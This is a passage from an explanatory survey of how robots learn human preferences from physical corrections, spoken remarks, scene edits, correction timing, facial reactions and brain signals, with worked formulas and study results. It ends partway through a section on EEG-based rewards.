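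All of these methods also need a list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) removes that need by training a neural network to score the person's actual input above slightly altered versions of it. The robot can then learn tasks that nobody anticipated, but the method doesn't identify which effects of a correction were accidental. If a correction happens to tilt the cup, the network learns to score that path above a similar one with less tilt, at least until other feedback contradicts it.

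### Side effects that a person accepts

The person foresees some side effects of a push and accepts them for the moment because there is no better way to make the correction.

In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), Li, Canberk and colleagues studied this with two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time, so pushing the first toward the correct side squeezed or stretched the bag, and pushing the second the same way restored its shape.

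The updates described above treat each push as independent evidence. A robot that does this will conclude from the first push that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape. One-at-a-time learning wouldn't reliably help, because the change in the bag's shape might be the largest effect of the push.

Li and colleagues score the whole series of pushes together. For each candidate objective, they add up the rewards of the paths after each push, giving earlier paths less weight, and subtract the total effort. They then compare the result with that of the best possible series of the same number of pushes under that objective. Even someone who cares a lot about the bag has to deform it briefly to get it to the other side, so a brief deformation is no longer strong evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag.

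Nine people tried this with real arms, and the robot had to identify their objective from three candidates:

| What the robot learned from | Correct objective identified |
|---|---|
| The whole series of pushes | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each push independently | 31% |

Treating the pushes as independent was no better than guessing at random among the three candidates, which would be right about 33% of the time. The final path was more informative but still misleading, because people couldn't get both the arms and the bag right at every point. In a simpler simulation with a single robot, the final path worked about as well as the full series.

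This is good evidence that the meaning of a push can depend on the pushes around it. But the robot only had to choose among three objectives that the experimenters had written. It also needs the best possible series of pushes for each candidate objective, which Li and colleagues calculate in advance. This calculation would be much harder with dozens of features and no short list of candidates.

### Adding words to the push

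Bajcsy and colleagues expected in 2017 that a robot would need to gather more information to find out what someone was trying to correct. One source is what people say while they push. If someone says "Keep it lower" and their push also tilts the object, the robot can more easily treat the tilt as an accident, because the person mentioned only height.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two using a pair of calls to a language model. In the first, the model receives the person's words and the feature changes from the push, and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. In the second, it proposes how much each weight should change and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The robot then updates each weight separately:

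change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + proposed change) / (Λσ² + 1)

σ² falls as the model's confidence rises. Λ sets how strongly the weight resists change, and it is very large for features the model marked as irrelevant.

Suppose the person says "lower" with the same push as before, which changes closeness by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2. The model marks only closeness as relevant and proposes raising its weight by 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, Λ is 2 for closeness. If the model has almost no confidence, σ² is very large and the weight rises by 0.3, as it would from the push alone. If the model has full confidence, σ² is zero and the weight rises by the full 0.9. When σ² is 1, the weight rises by (0.6 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.5. The weight on tilt hardly moves unless the model confidently proposes changing it.

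Abi Nader and colleagues tested this in simulation on a robot arm avoiding an obstacle and on a car avoiding traffic cones. They measured the error between the learned weights and the true ones, after putting both on the same scale.

| Simulated task | Pushes alone | Words only select which features to update | Pushes and words combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and obstacle | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
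| Car and cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Car, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes with several cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The combination did best in every row, but its margin varied widely. Abi Nader and colleagues report an overall reduction of more than 70% compared with pushes alone, with reductions in individual tasks ranging from 23% to 87%.

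The middle column is the most relevant to unintended effects, because there the words only filter the push. Filtering nearly halved the error in the puddle task, where a swerve around the cone also changed the car's distance from the puddle. In the arm task, filtering made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from the language model's suggestions about how much to change the weights.

Some of that gain probably comes from the model's general knowledge rather than from what the person said. Across the driving tasks, the error was 0.514 with pushes alone, 0.277 when the person added only "Be careful," and 0.167 when the person added "Steer clear of the cone." "Be careful" doesn't mention a cone, but the model also receives the push's effects and can infer that a driver who swerved away from a cone probably wanted to avoid it. Such inferences help with ordinary preferences but could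 be wrong for someone with unusual ones.

Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a version they call language only. In the arm task, its error was 0.0427, compared with 0.0444 for the full combination, a difference smaller than the reported margins of error. This version left the feature changes caused by the push out of the final formula but still gave them to the language model, so the result doesn't show that the push was unnecessary. When the team withheld those changes from the language model too, the model handled vague phrases such as "Stay away!" poorly and the error rose.

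The language-only version also did worse with real people. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and their voice, and the full combination produced significantly lower error than pushes or language alone. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any single feature. One person said "stay away" while mistakenly steering toward the obstacle, and the combined update did not learn to approach it. As in the earlier robot study, participants found the better learner more understandable but not significantly more predictable.

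The method relies on a fixed list of features and on a language model whose confidence matches how often it is right. Abi Nader and colleagues didn't test that second assumption directly. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, so a current one might handle indirect phrases better. The method is also slow, taking roughly three to six seconds to record, transcribe and interpret a remark, when the whole movement in the cup studies took only fifteen. The team expects faster models to cut this delay to less than a second.

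Words can also clarify full demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through the whole task. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a method that uses language to identify which parts of the scene matter. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Suppose a cup stands right next to a laptop, and someone who cares only about the laptop pulls the robot arm away from it. The pull also moves the arm away from the cup, and it may move the arm away from the edge of the table and change its posture. More pulls of the same kind won't help the robot tell whether the person cares about the laptop or the cup, because the two stay side by side.

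*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting the person move the objects instead of pushing the robot. Its method, FERRET, replays the same robot motion while the person rearranges a virtual version of the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup alone, only the laptop can explain why the motion became acceptable, because the robot's speed, posture and path length stayed the same.

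They tested this on the laptop-and-cup problem. Each example was a series of scenes running from bad to acceptable, and the robot had to learn which areas to avoid. When only the arm moved in the examples, all the models learned to avoid the area around both objects instead of just the laptop.

When the examples moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right preference. It represents a scene by the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop left changes the representation in the same way as moving the gripper right, except that the gripper's position relative to the cup stays the same. Two other models, which had to infer the relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area. An older method that FERRET builds on couldn't connect the preference to the laptop at all. The right kind of correction was therefore necessary here, but it worked well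 only with a suitable representation of the scene.

Moving an object shows which object matters, but not necessarily why. The person may want the robot to avoid all laptops, all electronics, or only this laptop because it is open. The robot can consider these explanations only if its description of the scene includes the relevant object types and attributes, which Ngui and colleagues specified by hand. Moving the laptop also changes its distance from the cup, so an edit, like a push, can have side effects if the person cares about how the objects are arranged.

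Scene edits can't teach a robot to move more slowly or hold the cup upright, so Ngui and colleagues intend them to complement pushes. They also don't help when a correction is urgent, because a person who sees coffee about to spill will grab the arm rather than rearrange a virtual table.

So far, only Ngui and colleagues have tried the method, and they generated all the examples themselves, knowing which object mattered and which one to leave alone. An ordinary user might move the cup to reach the laptop, or tidy the whole table, and the robot would again have to work out which changes the person meant as a correction. The team plans a user study on how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

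## How can a robot notice that a correction concerns something it does not know about?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person wants to change. When it doesn't, as with the push away from the laptop, the robot can learn something false about a feature it does have. For example, a robot that represents only height above the table might carry a cup closer to a seated person than she likes. If she pushes the arm away and the cup happens to drop slightly, the robot would infer that she wants it carried lower.

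Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use this example to introduce hypothesis-space misspecification, where the person's objective lies outside the set of objectives the robot can consider. The cup still passes too close to her, so she keeps pushing, and each push wrongly adds to the weight on closeness to the table. Updating only the feature that changed most doesn't help, because the robot has only one feature.

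### Why uncertainty over the known objectives doesn't help

A more cautious robot could assign a probability to each of several hypotheses. But those probabilities have to add up to one, so the robot can only compare its hypotheses with each other.

Suppose the robot starts with equal probability on "she wants the cup lower" and "she likes the height as it is". A mostly sideways push fits neither. Say the noisily rational model gives such a push a 2% chance under the first hypothesis and a 1% chance under the second. Bayes' rule divides each by their total, so the robot puts 67% on "lower". After four such pushes it puts 94% on "lower", even though each push was very unlikely under that hypothesis too.

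The robot would need to track how poorly its best hypothesis explains the person's push. It could do this by treating the rationality coefficient β as unknown and estimating it together with the weights. If the push looks nearly random under every objective, the estimate of β is low and the robot learns little from the push. Bobu and colleagues say joint estimation would be ideal but is too slow to run while the arm is moving, so they estimate β first and the weights afterwards.

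### Measuring wasted effort

Their shortcut relies on people not wanting to work harder than necessary. Someone who wants the cup lower should push it down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, they have used a lot of effort for a small change in height, so they probably weren't trying to lower it.

The robot bends its path in the direction of the push, as before, and calculates the new feature values. It then searches for the least effortful push that would have produced the same values. If u is the actual push, u* the efficient one and k the number of dimensions in which a person can push, the estimate is

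β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

The difference in brackets is the wasted effort. The formula comes from the noisily rational model, under which the probability of the actual push is proportional to β^(k/2) × exp(−β × wasted effort). The exponential favors a small β when the waste is large, while β^(k/2) favors a large β because a more precise person's pushes cluster more tightly around the efficient one. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives k/(2β) = wasted effort, which rearranges to the formula.

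Suppose a push has two components, sideways and down, and only the downward one affects height. The person pushes with (3, 4), so the efficient push is (0, 4). Their squared lengths are 25 and 16, so the waste is 9 and β is 2/18, or about 0.11. If the person pushes with (0.5, 4) instead, the waste is 0.25 and β is 4.

The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes, so someone who shoves the arm in a hurry gets a lower β than someone who nudges it at the same angle. Doubling the force to (6, 8) makes the efficient push (0, 8) and the waste 36, and β falls to about 0.03.

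### From beta to a smaller update

A β of 0.11 means little by itself, so Bobu and colleagues calibrated β on recorded pushes. They knew what each person had been trying to correct, so they could label each push as relevant or irrelevant to the robot's features. They then fitted a separate distribution to each group's β values. When someone pushes the robot, it calculates β for that push and compares how likely that value is under each distribution. If the value is nine times as likely under the irrelevant distribution, and both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the push is relevant is 10%.

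The new update has the same form as the old one, with an extra factor s between 0 and 1:

new weights = current weights + α s ΔΦ

s = p exp(θ · ΔΦ) / [p exp(θ · ΔΦ) + (1 − p) N(ΔΦ)]

Here p is the probability of relevance, ΔΦ is the change in features, and θ is the list of new weights. N, a bell curve centered on no change, describes the side effects the robot expects from an irrelevant push. (Bobu and colleagues write the objective as a cost, so their version has minus signs.) Because the new weights appear on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically. The robot makes the full update when p is 1 and keeps its old weights when p is 0.

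In between, s can differ a lot from p. Suppose p is 0.1, α is 0.5, the current weight is zero and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.22. A feature change of 0.2 gives an s of about 0.09, so the robot learns almost nothing. A change of 0.8 gives an s of about 0.98, because such a large side effect is nearly impossible under the bell curve. The robot then makes almost the full update from a push that it considered 90% likely to be irrelevant. The result therefore depends heavily on the curve's width. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the team's 2020 extension, reports that the width still has to be set using the calibration data, with no automatic method.

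### Twelve recorded volunteers, then twelve live ones

To collect the calibration data, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. Each person pushed once per run while the arm followed a fixed path and learned nothing. The team then varied which features the robot was assumed to know about, so the same recorded push could count as relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another. Any difference in β therefore can't come from people pushing more carefully in one condition.

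Relevant pushes had a significantly higher β than irrelevant ones (p = 0.0017). The β values for irrelevant pushes clustered near zero, while those for relevant pushes varied widely, which the team attributes to differences in how well people made the corrections. The effect is reliable but not large, since the reported test statistic implies that relevance explains only about 2% of the variation in β. This may be partly because β rises sharply when a push is almost perfectly efficient, which spreads out the values for relevant pushes.

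The irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions from them.

In the live study, 12 people who had never used the robot corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for the fault in only half of the tasks. Each person tried both the ordinary update and the relevance-weighted one without being told how they worked. The main measure was regret, here the difference in feature totals between the robot's actual path and the ideal one.

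| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with weighting (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights moved | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with weighting (p = 0.0025) |

Weighting reduced false lessons with no detectable loss of real ones, although twelve people are too few to rule out a small loss. Participants also noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the weighted robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to keep the cup upright. It can only avoid changing the cup's height while someone straightens it.

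### What a low beta can mean

The push of (3, 4) might have any of three explanations. The person might be steering the cup around a laptop that the robot doesn't represent, trying to lower the cup but pushing from an awkward angle, or stumbling. β is 0.11 in all three cases, but the robot should find out about the laptop in the first, learn that the person wants the cup lower in the second, and learn nothing in the third. The weighted update reduces how much the robot learns from the push in every case. This is right for the stumble, but it wastes information about height in the awkward push and doesn't help the robot find out about the laptop.

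Bobu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the extension, where they say their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. One of their experiments shows how easily that model can be wrong. They asked 12 people to guide the arm through a full demonstration while keeping the cup close to the table. The robot measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal demonstration dropped straight to the table and then moved along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural. When the robot evaluated each demonstration separately, it interpreted them as noisy, even though it had the right feature and nobody had been clumsy. It identified the objective clearly only after combining all 12.

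A high β doesn't establish intent either. Someone who rests an elbow on the robot's arm pushes it straight down, which is an efficient way to lower a cup. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a person whose push looks irrelevant may have meant to correct something else "or possibly nothing at all", but every push they recorded was deliberate. Their studies test whether β separates known features from unknown ones, but don't test how well it separates corrections from accidents. A hard knock can also have a side effect large enough to bring s close to 1 even when β is low.

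The right response to a low β also depends on the setting. The 2020 extension by Bobu and colleagues suggests that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while for a robot assisting a person nearby, it may be appropriate to discard the unexplained input and carry on. Discarding the input protects the weights, but the cup keeps passing too close to the person, and carrying on is a safety problem if they were trying to stop the robot.

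### When the robot can explain almost anything

Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that a correction will concern a missing one, but it also makes any features that are still missing harder to detect.

Suppose the robot now represents distance from the laptop as well as height, and the person pushes with (3, 4) to move the cup away from her body. If the laptop is on her side of the table, the push changes both known features. Only (3, 4) produces exactly those two changes, so the actual push is also the efficient one. The wasted effort is therefore zero, and β has no upper limit. The robot previously had low confidence in its explanation, but now it has full confidence in a wrong one. Bobu and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating β separately for each feature, but a longer list of features still gives the robot more chances to find one that fits the push.

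They saw a version of this in their demonstrations. The robot knew about efficiency, the table and the laptop, but 12 people guided its arm to keep the cup away from their bodies. From one starting position, the robot correctly lacked confidence in every objective. From another, some people's paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from such a path that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths passed closer to the laptop, which left the robot unsure. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot still favored the laptop as the explanation, but with less confidence than when people really had been avoiding the laptop.

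Varied evidence helps because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit every case. Bobu and colleagues call it a fundamental problem that a robot with an expressive hypothesis space can never tell from a single input that something is missing. But a person correcting a robot at home may give it only one or two pushes, probably in similar situations.

### Asking the person to demonstrate the missing feature

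Shrinking the update stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it needs a new feature to learn what the correction was meant to teach. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for a new feature whenever β falls below a threshold.

The person responds with what the team calls feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, they place the gripper above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. Each trace only has to start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak, so the person doesn't have to demonstrate the whole task.

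The robot trains a neural network φ to give each state a value between 0 and 1. Because the feature should weaken along each trace, any earlier state should score higher than any later one. The network models each comparison as

P(state a has more of the feature than state b) = exp(φ(a)) / (exp(φ(a)) + exp(φ(b)))

This extracts a lot of data from a short movement. The traces averaged 39 states, which gives 741 ordered pairs per trace, or 7,410 from ten traces of that length. The training also encourages all traces to start at similar values and end at similar values. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the original push it couldn't explain.

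In tests on a real seven-joint arm, an expert taught the robot features such as distance from a laptop or a person. Bobu and colleagues compared the results with a method that infers the whole objective from complete demonstrations. Feature traces gave more accurate objectives at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states. However, the network picked up accidental correlations when it received both positions and orientations, so the robot can misread a lesson about a new feature much as it misreads a push. To avoid this, the team trained each feature on only positions or only orientations.

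Twelve non-experts then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. Objectives that combined these features using expert corrections still performed better than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

But the experimenters told participants which feature to teach, so participants mostly skipped the hardest step, which is realizing what the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues note that they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, such as when someone pushes the arm because its path felt wrong. People might also not know how to demonstrate something abstract, such as comfort.

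The method also assumes that a deliberate correction triggered the request, and that the person therefore knows what they were trying to fix. If they only bumped the arm, the robot asks them to demonstrate a feature that doesn't exist. The published procedure goes straight from a low β to collecting traces, with no step in which the person can say the contact was an accident.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to a robot that starts with no features. A person teaches it features one at a time, then teaches it how to combine them. Mehta and Losey later tested this method on a real arm with a simulated teacher that gave ten traces for each missing feature, and their own network, which has no feature list, still did better. The 2022 method also failed to link a preference to the laptop in the scene-editing tests by Ngui and colleagues.

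### Naming the feature in words

People can often name what the robot is missing faster than they can demonstrate it. For example, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies the object and hints at the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to update the feature list from such remarks. The model first checks whether the existing features cover what the person said. β serves the same purpose for a push, but it is based on the person's wasted effort rather than their words.

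If the features aren't sufficient, the model proposes a new one and writes the code to measure it. It then checks for features that are too narrow and broadens them, for example by extending "distance from the laptop" to cover all electronics. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns the feature weights separately, from demonstrations.

The FLEX team tested this in a simulated grid world with different faults in the robot's starting features. In the table below, a score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst. One alternative to FLEX only adds features, another only removes features from a long starting list, and a third asks the language model to rewrite the list in one go.

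| Fault in the feature list | Only adds | Only removes | Rewrites in one go | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Feature too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Irrelevant feature | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three faults | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The robot therefore has to remove irrelevant features as well as add the right one. In a longer test with a simulated arm, FLEX learned the person's preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well through five. The alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features. Removing such features should also limit the problem of having an explanation for every push, though the team didn't test this.

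Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding their intent than the methods that only add or only remove features. FLEX also did significantly better than the add-only method at avoiding unintended consequences, but its advantage over the remove-only method fell just short of significance. However, the experimenters had assigned the preferences, and all of them were common sense, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The team says that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. A language model can't infer from general knowledge that a particular person wants the cup kept away from a wooden bowl.

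FLEX also needs a text description of the scene, and the team leaves adding camera images and other sensor data to future work. Because typed complaints are almost always deliberate, the experiments couldn't show whether the system would invent a feature to explain an accidental push.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that has the right features but can't tell whether a person cares about all of them. If someone's demonstrations carry a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The model multiplies each feature's weight by that feature's own β, so it predicts the same behavior whether the weight or the β is zero, and no number of similar demonstrations can show which one is zero.

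The robot uses simulated behavior to estimate how much each feature would vary if someone were attending to it, and picks out the features that vary more than that. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the experimenters made sure that the robot named the right feature. The robot's learned objective improved slightly after this request, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got slightly worse when the robot asked without an explanation or first showed what it had learned so far.

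Most of that benefit came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. Because it had directed people's attention to one feature, it could give more weight to their behavior on that feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. However, people who only watched the robot's current behavior often misidentified the feature it was unsure about, which suggests that a robot that just stops and looks confused won't reliably get the demonstrations it needs.

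This robot can only name features on its list. If it has no concept of a laptop, it can report that it can't explain a push, but not that the laptop was the reason for it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. A similar question would help after an unexplained push, because someone who had only bumped into the arm could answer that nothing needs to change.

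## What do people reveal without meaning to teach?

Someone who grabs a robot's arm usually means to tell it where to go. They also reveal, probably without meaning to, when they ran out of patience. In the biologists' terms used earlier, the push is a signal and its timing is a cue. A grimace is also a cue, and so is a vase that is still intact after a year in someone's home. Such cues can be good evidence of what people want, even though people don't intend them to teach anything.

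### The moment someone steps in

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested what a robot can learn from the timing of a correction. They used recordings of 120 people supervising a seven-joint arm that placed colored shapes in matching holes. People could grab and move the arm at any time. The researchers analyzed 876 corrections, all from the first 90% of the arm's planned movement, so that there was enough movement before and after each one to compare.

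Their method turns every correction into pairs of moments, one preferred to the other. A small neural network then learns to give each moment a value V, so that the preferred one scores higher:

P(a is preferred to b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) / σ)

F is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any difference into a probability, and σ is the assumed noise. With the paper's σ of 0.1, a moment that scores 0.1 higher than another has an 84% chance of being preferred.

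After the person steps in, the pairs are easy to construct, because the path they chose should score above the one the robot had planned. Before that, the person only watched, so Wang and Fitzgerald had to guess how the person's opinion of the robot changed. One hypothesis is a steady decline, in which each moment seems worse than the last until the person steps in. The other is a peak and drop, in which the robot seems to be doing well up to some point and then gets worse. Nobody can observe the peak, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and retraining the network.

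They tested the learned values by using them to infer where the shape should go and to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| What the network learned from | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
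| Corrected path against planned path, each as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak and drop before the correction | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

These figures come from the runs that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose their settings, and the final comparison gave broadly similar results. The steady-decline version did well at inferring the goal from only the robot's own movement and the moment when someone stopped it, without data on where the person moved the arm. Some of this success may come from the movement itself, since in about half of the planned failures the arm was heading for a spot near the right hole.

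The steady-decline version may have done better than the peak-and-drop version because it has one fewer unknown to estimate, so its results don't establish that people's opinions really fall steadily. Both versions did better when they compared only neighbouring moments instead of all pairs, so an intervention may reveal more about what has just changed than about the whole movement.

A model that combined the point-by-point comparisons with steady decline performed about as well on each test as the better of the two alone. It also did not do significantly worse on people missing from its training data. But the forecasts cover only movements that someone corrected, so they predict when a person will step in but not whether they will. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to change what a robot does.

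Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tried to predict whether and when people would correct a robot arm, using 3,585 corrections and movements that nobody corrected. Their model, which used seven properties of the arm's motion, did better than one that used only efficiency, the noisily rational model's usual explanation for such corrections. Removing the measure of whether the arm was heading straight for the goal made predictions of mid-movement corrections worse, while removing the distance to the goal improved them. People therefore seem to pay more attention to where the arm is heading than to how far it still has to go.

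Timing also helped to identify the goal at the start of a correction, when the only other information was where the person had grasped the gripper and which way they first moved it. This held for corrections in the first 90% of the movement, but when last-moment corrections were included, adding timing made the inference worse than using the grasp alone. By the end of a correction, timing added nothing, because people usually let go right next to the correct hole.

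### Expectations change when people step in

How soon someone steps in also depends on what they think of the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each supervise 64 placements. Half supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts if left alone, and the rest supervised an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. The team also varied legibility, which is how early an observer can tell where the arm is going.

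People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the team had expected them to trust it and wait longer. When the arm moved efficiently or legibly, people corrected the competent robot with about 14% to 16% of its path left, and the incompetent one with only about 4% or 5% left. The team suggests that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, a robot that interprets an early correction as a sign of a serious mistake may be wrong, because the timing may only reflect how competent people think it is.

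| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Movements that would have succeeded, but people corrected them | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Movements that would have failed, but people left them alone | 2.8% | 11.3% |

Legibility did not significantly affect either rate. The rate of unnecessary corrections varied widely between people, so a few participants probably made most of them.

An unnecessary correction is deliberate, so a perfect detector of intent would accept it. But robots that learn from pushes treat any correction as a sign that their objective was wrong. By the rates above, roughly 23% of the corrections to the competent robot were to movements that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues consider these less harmful than missed corrections, because the person still guides the shape to the right place. That is true if the robot learns only where the shape should go, but it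 may also wrongly conclude that its original plan was bad.

### What silence means

Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. How safe this is depends on how many failures people let through.

In the 2025 study, the rates in the table imply that about 1% of the competent robot's uncorrected movements were failures, compared with about 26% for the incompetent robot. Silence was therefore probably a weaker endorsement of the robot that failed more often. The paper concludes the opposite, reporting 7.1% for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one. That conclusion is doubtful because those figures don't fit the paper's other rates, given how many failures the team built into each condition.

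The participants were also unusually attentive, because they had nothing else to do and believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded. Suppose a robot thinks a movement is equally likely to be good or bad, and its supervisor behaves like the participants who watched the competent robot. If the supervisor doesn't step in, the probability that the movement was good rises to 97%. It rises only to 65% if the supervisor is looking at their phone half the time, and stays at 50% if they have left the room. A robot that can't tell whether anyone is watching will therefore conclude far too much from the fact that nobody stepped in.

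A person may also see the fault and put up with it. Getting up to straighten a slightly crooked cup may be more trouble than it's worth. We can then infer from their silence that the fault bothers them less than fixing it would, but not that they want the cup crooked.

### Faces

People also react to robots in ways they don't choose. Cui, Zhang and colleagues tried to learn from facial expressions and head movements not intended as feedback in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. The team told them only that it was recording their reactions for research, whereas researchers in earlier studies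 had asked people to teach with their faces.

Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched each face next to a version of the game with the objects disguised, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0, they averaged 0.21. The faces did contain information about the objects' value, but only one researcher, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance, and the others couldn't extract it reliably.

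The team then trained a neural network on facial muscle movements and head motion around each event, and the network also ranked the objects significantly better than chance. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its estimate of the ranking from their reactions as it drove. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi with nine of the ten, and with seven it ended up favoring a ranking that would lead to the best driving.

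The network receives only the reaction, not the state of the game, so the team could also apply it to a task in which a robot arm sorted cans for recycling. Averaged over all the observers, its ranking of eight arm movements scored 0.70 on the same scale. But in both tasks people sat alone in a room with little else to react to. Cui and colleagues note that in other settings a robot would first have to work out whether a reaction was about the robot.

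For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it, alone or in groups. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned, and people visibly reacted to all but one.

| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
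| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because an interaction lasted more than five minutes on average, which left much more time for a smile than a single error did. Even so, a smile by itself was very weak evidence of an error. A grimace was much better evidence, but nearly four in five errors didn't produce one.

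People took an average of 19 seconds to react after an error first became visible, and the delay varied widely, so a robot that linked each reaction to its last few actions would often identify the wrong cause. Three of the seven returning visitors also reacted visibly when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. Other people mistook correct behavior, such as the deliberately tight grip on the cup, for an error.

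Groups gave the robot more useful information than people on their own did, but also more distraction. Each minute, groups spoke about 2.8 sentences that added information about the robot or its task and 4.2 irrelevant ones, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for people on their own. Stiber and colleagues argue that what counts as noise depends on the question being asked. Someone who worries aloud that the cup will fall is revealing how much they trust the robot, even though they aren't reporting an error.

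Training a model on the person it will observe may help it recognize their reactions. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used cameras worn around the neck to record 25 people's faces as they watched videos of humans and robots, some of which showed failures. On people it had never seen, their best model identified reactions to failure with 65.8% accuracy. Always answering "no failure" would have scored about 58%, because that share of the frames was neutral. After training on 5% of one person's own data, the model reached 84.7% on the rest. But the team picked that 5% at random, so moments from the same reaction could end up in both the training and the test data, and the result doesn't establish that a short calibration would work on new errors. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success when models are trained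 and tested on the same person, but it doesn't test them on unseen people.

### Brain signals

When someone notices an error, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect (EEG). In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles.

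A neural network estimates the probability that a stretch of EEG contains the response, and the robot receives a reward of 1 minus that probability. If the network estimates an 80% probability that the person saw an error, the reward is 0.2. Kim and colleagues combined this reward with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

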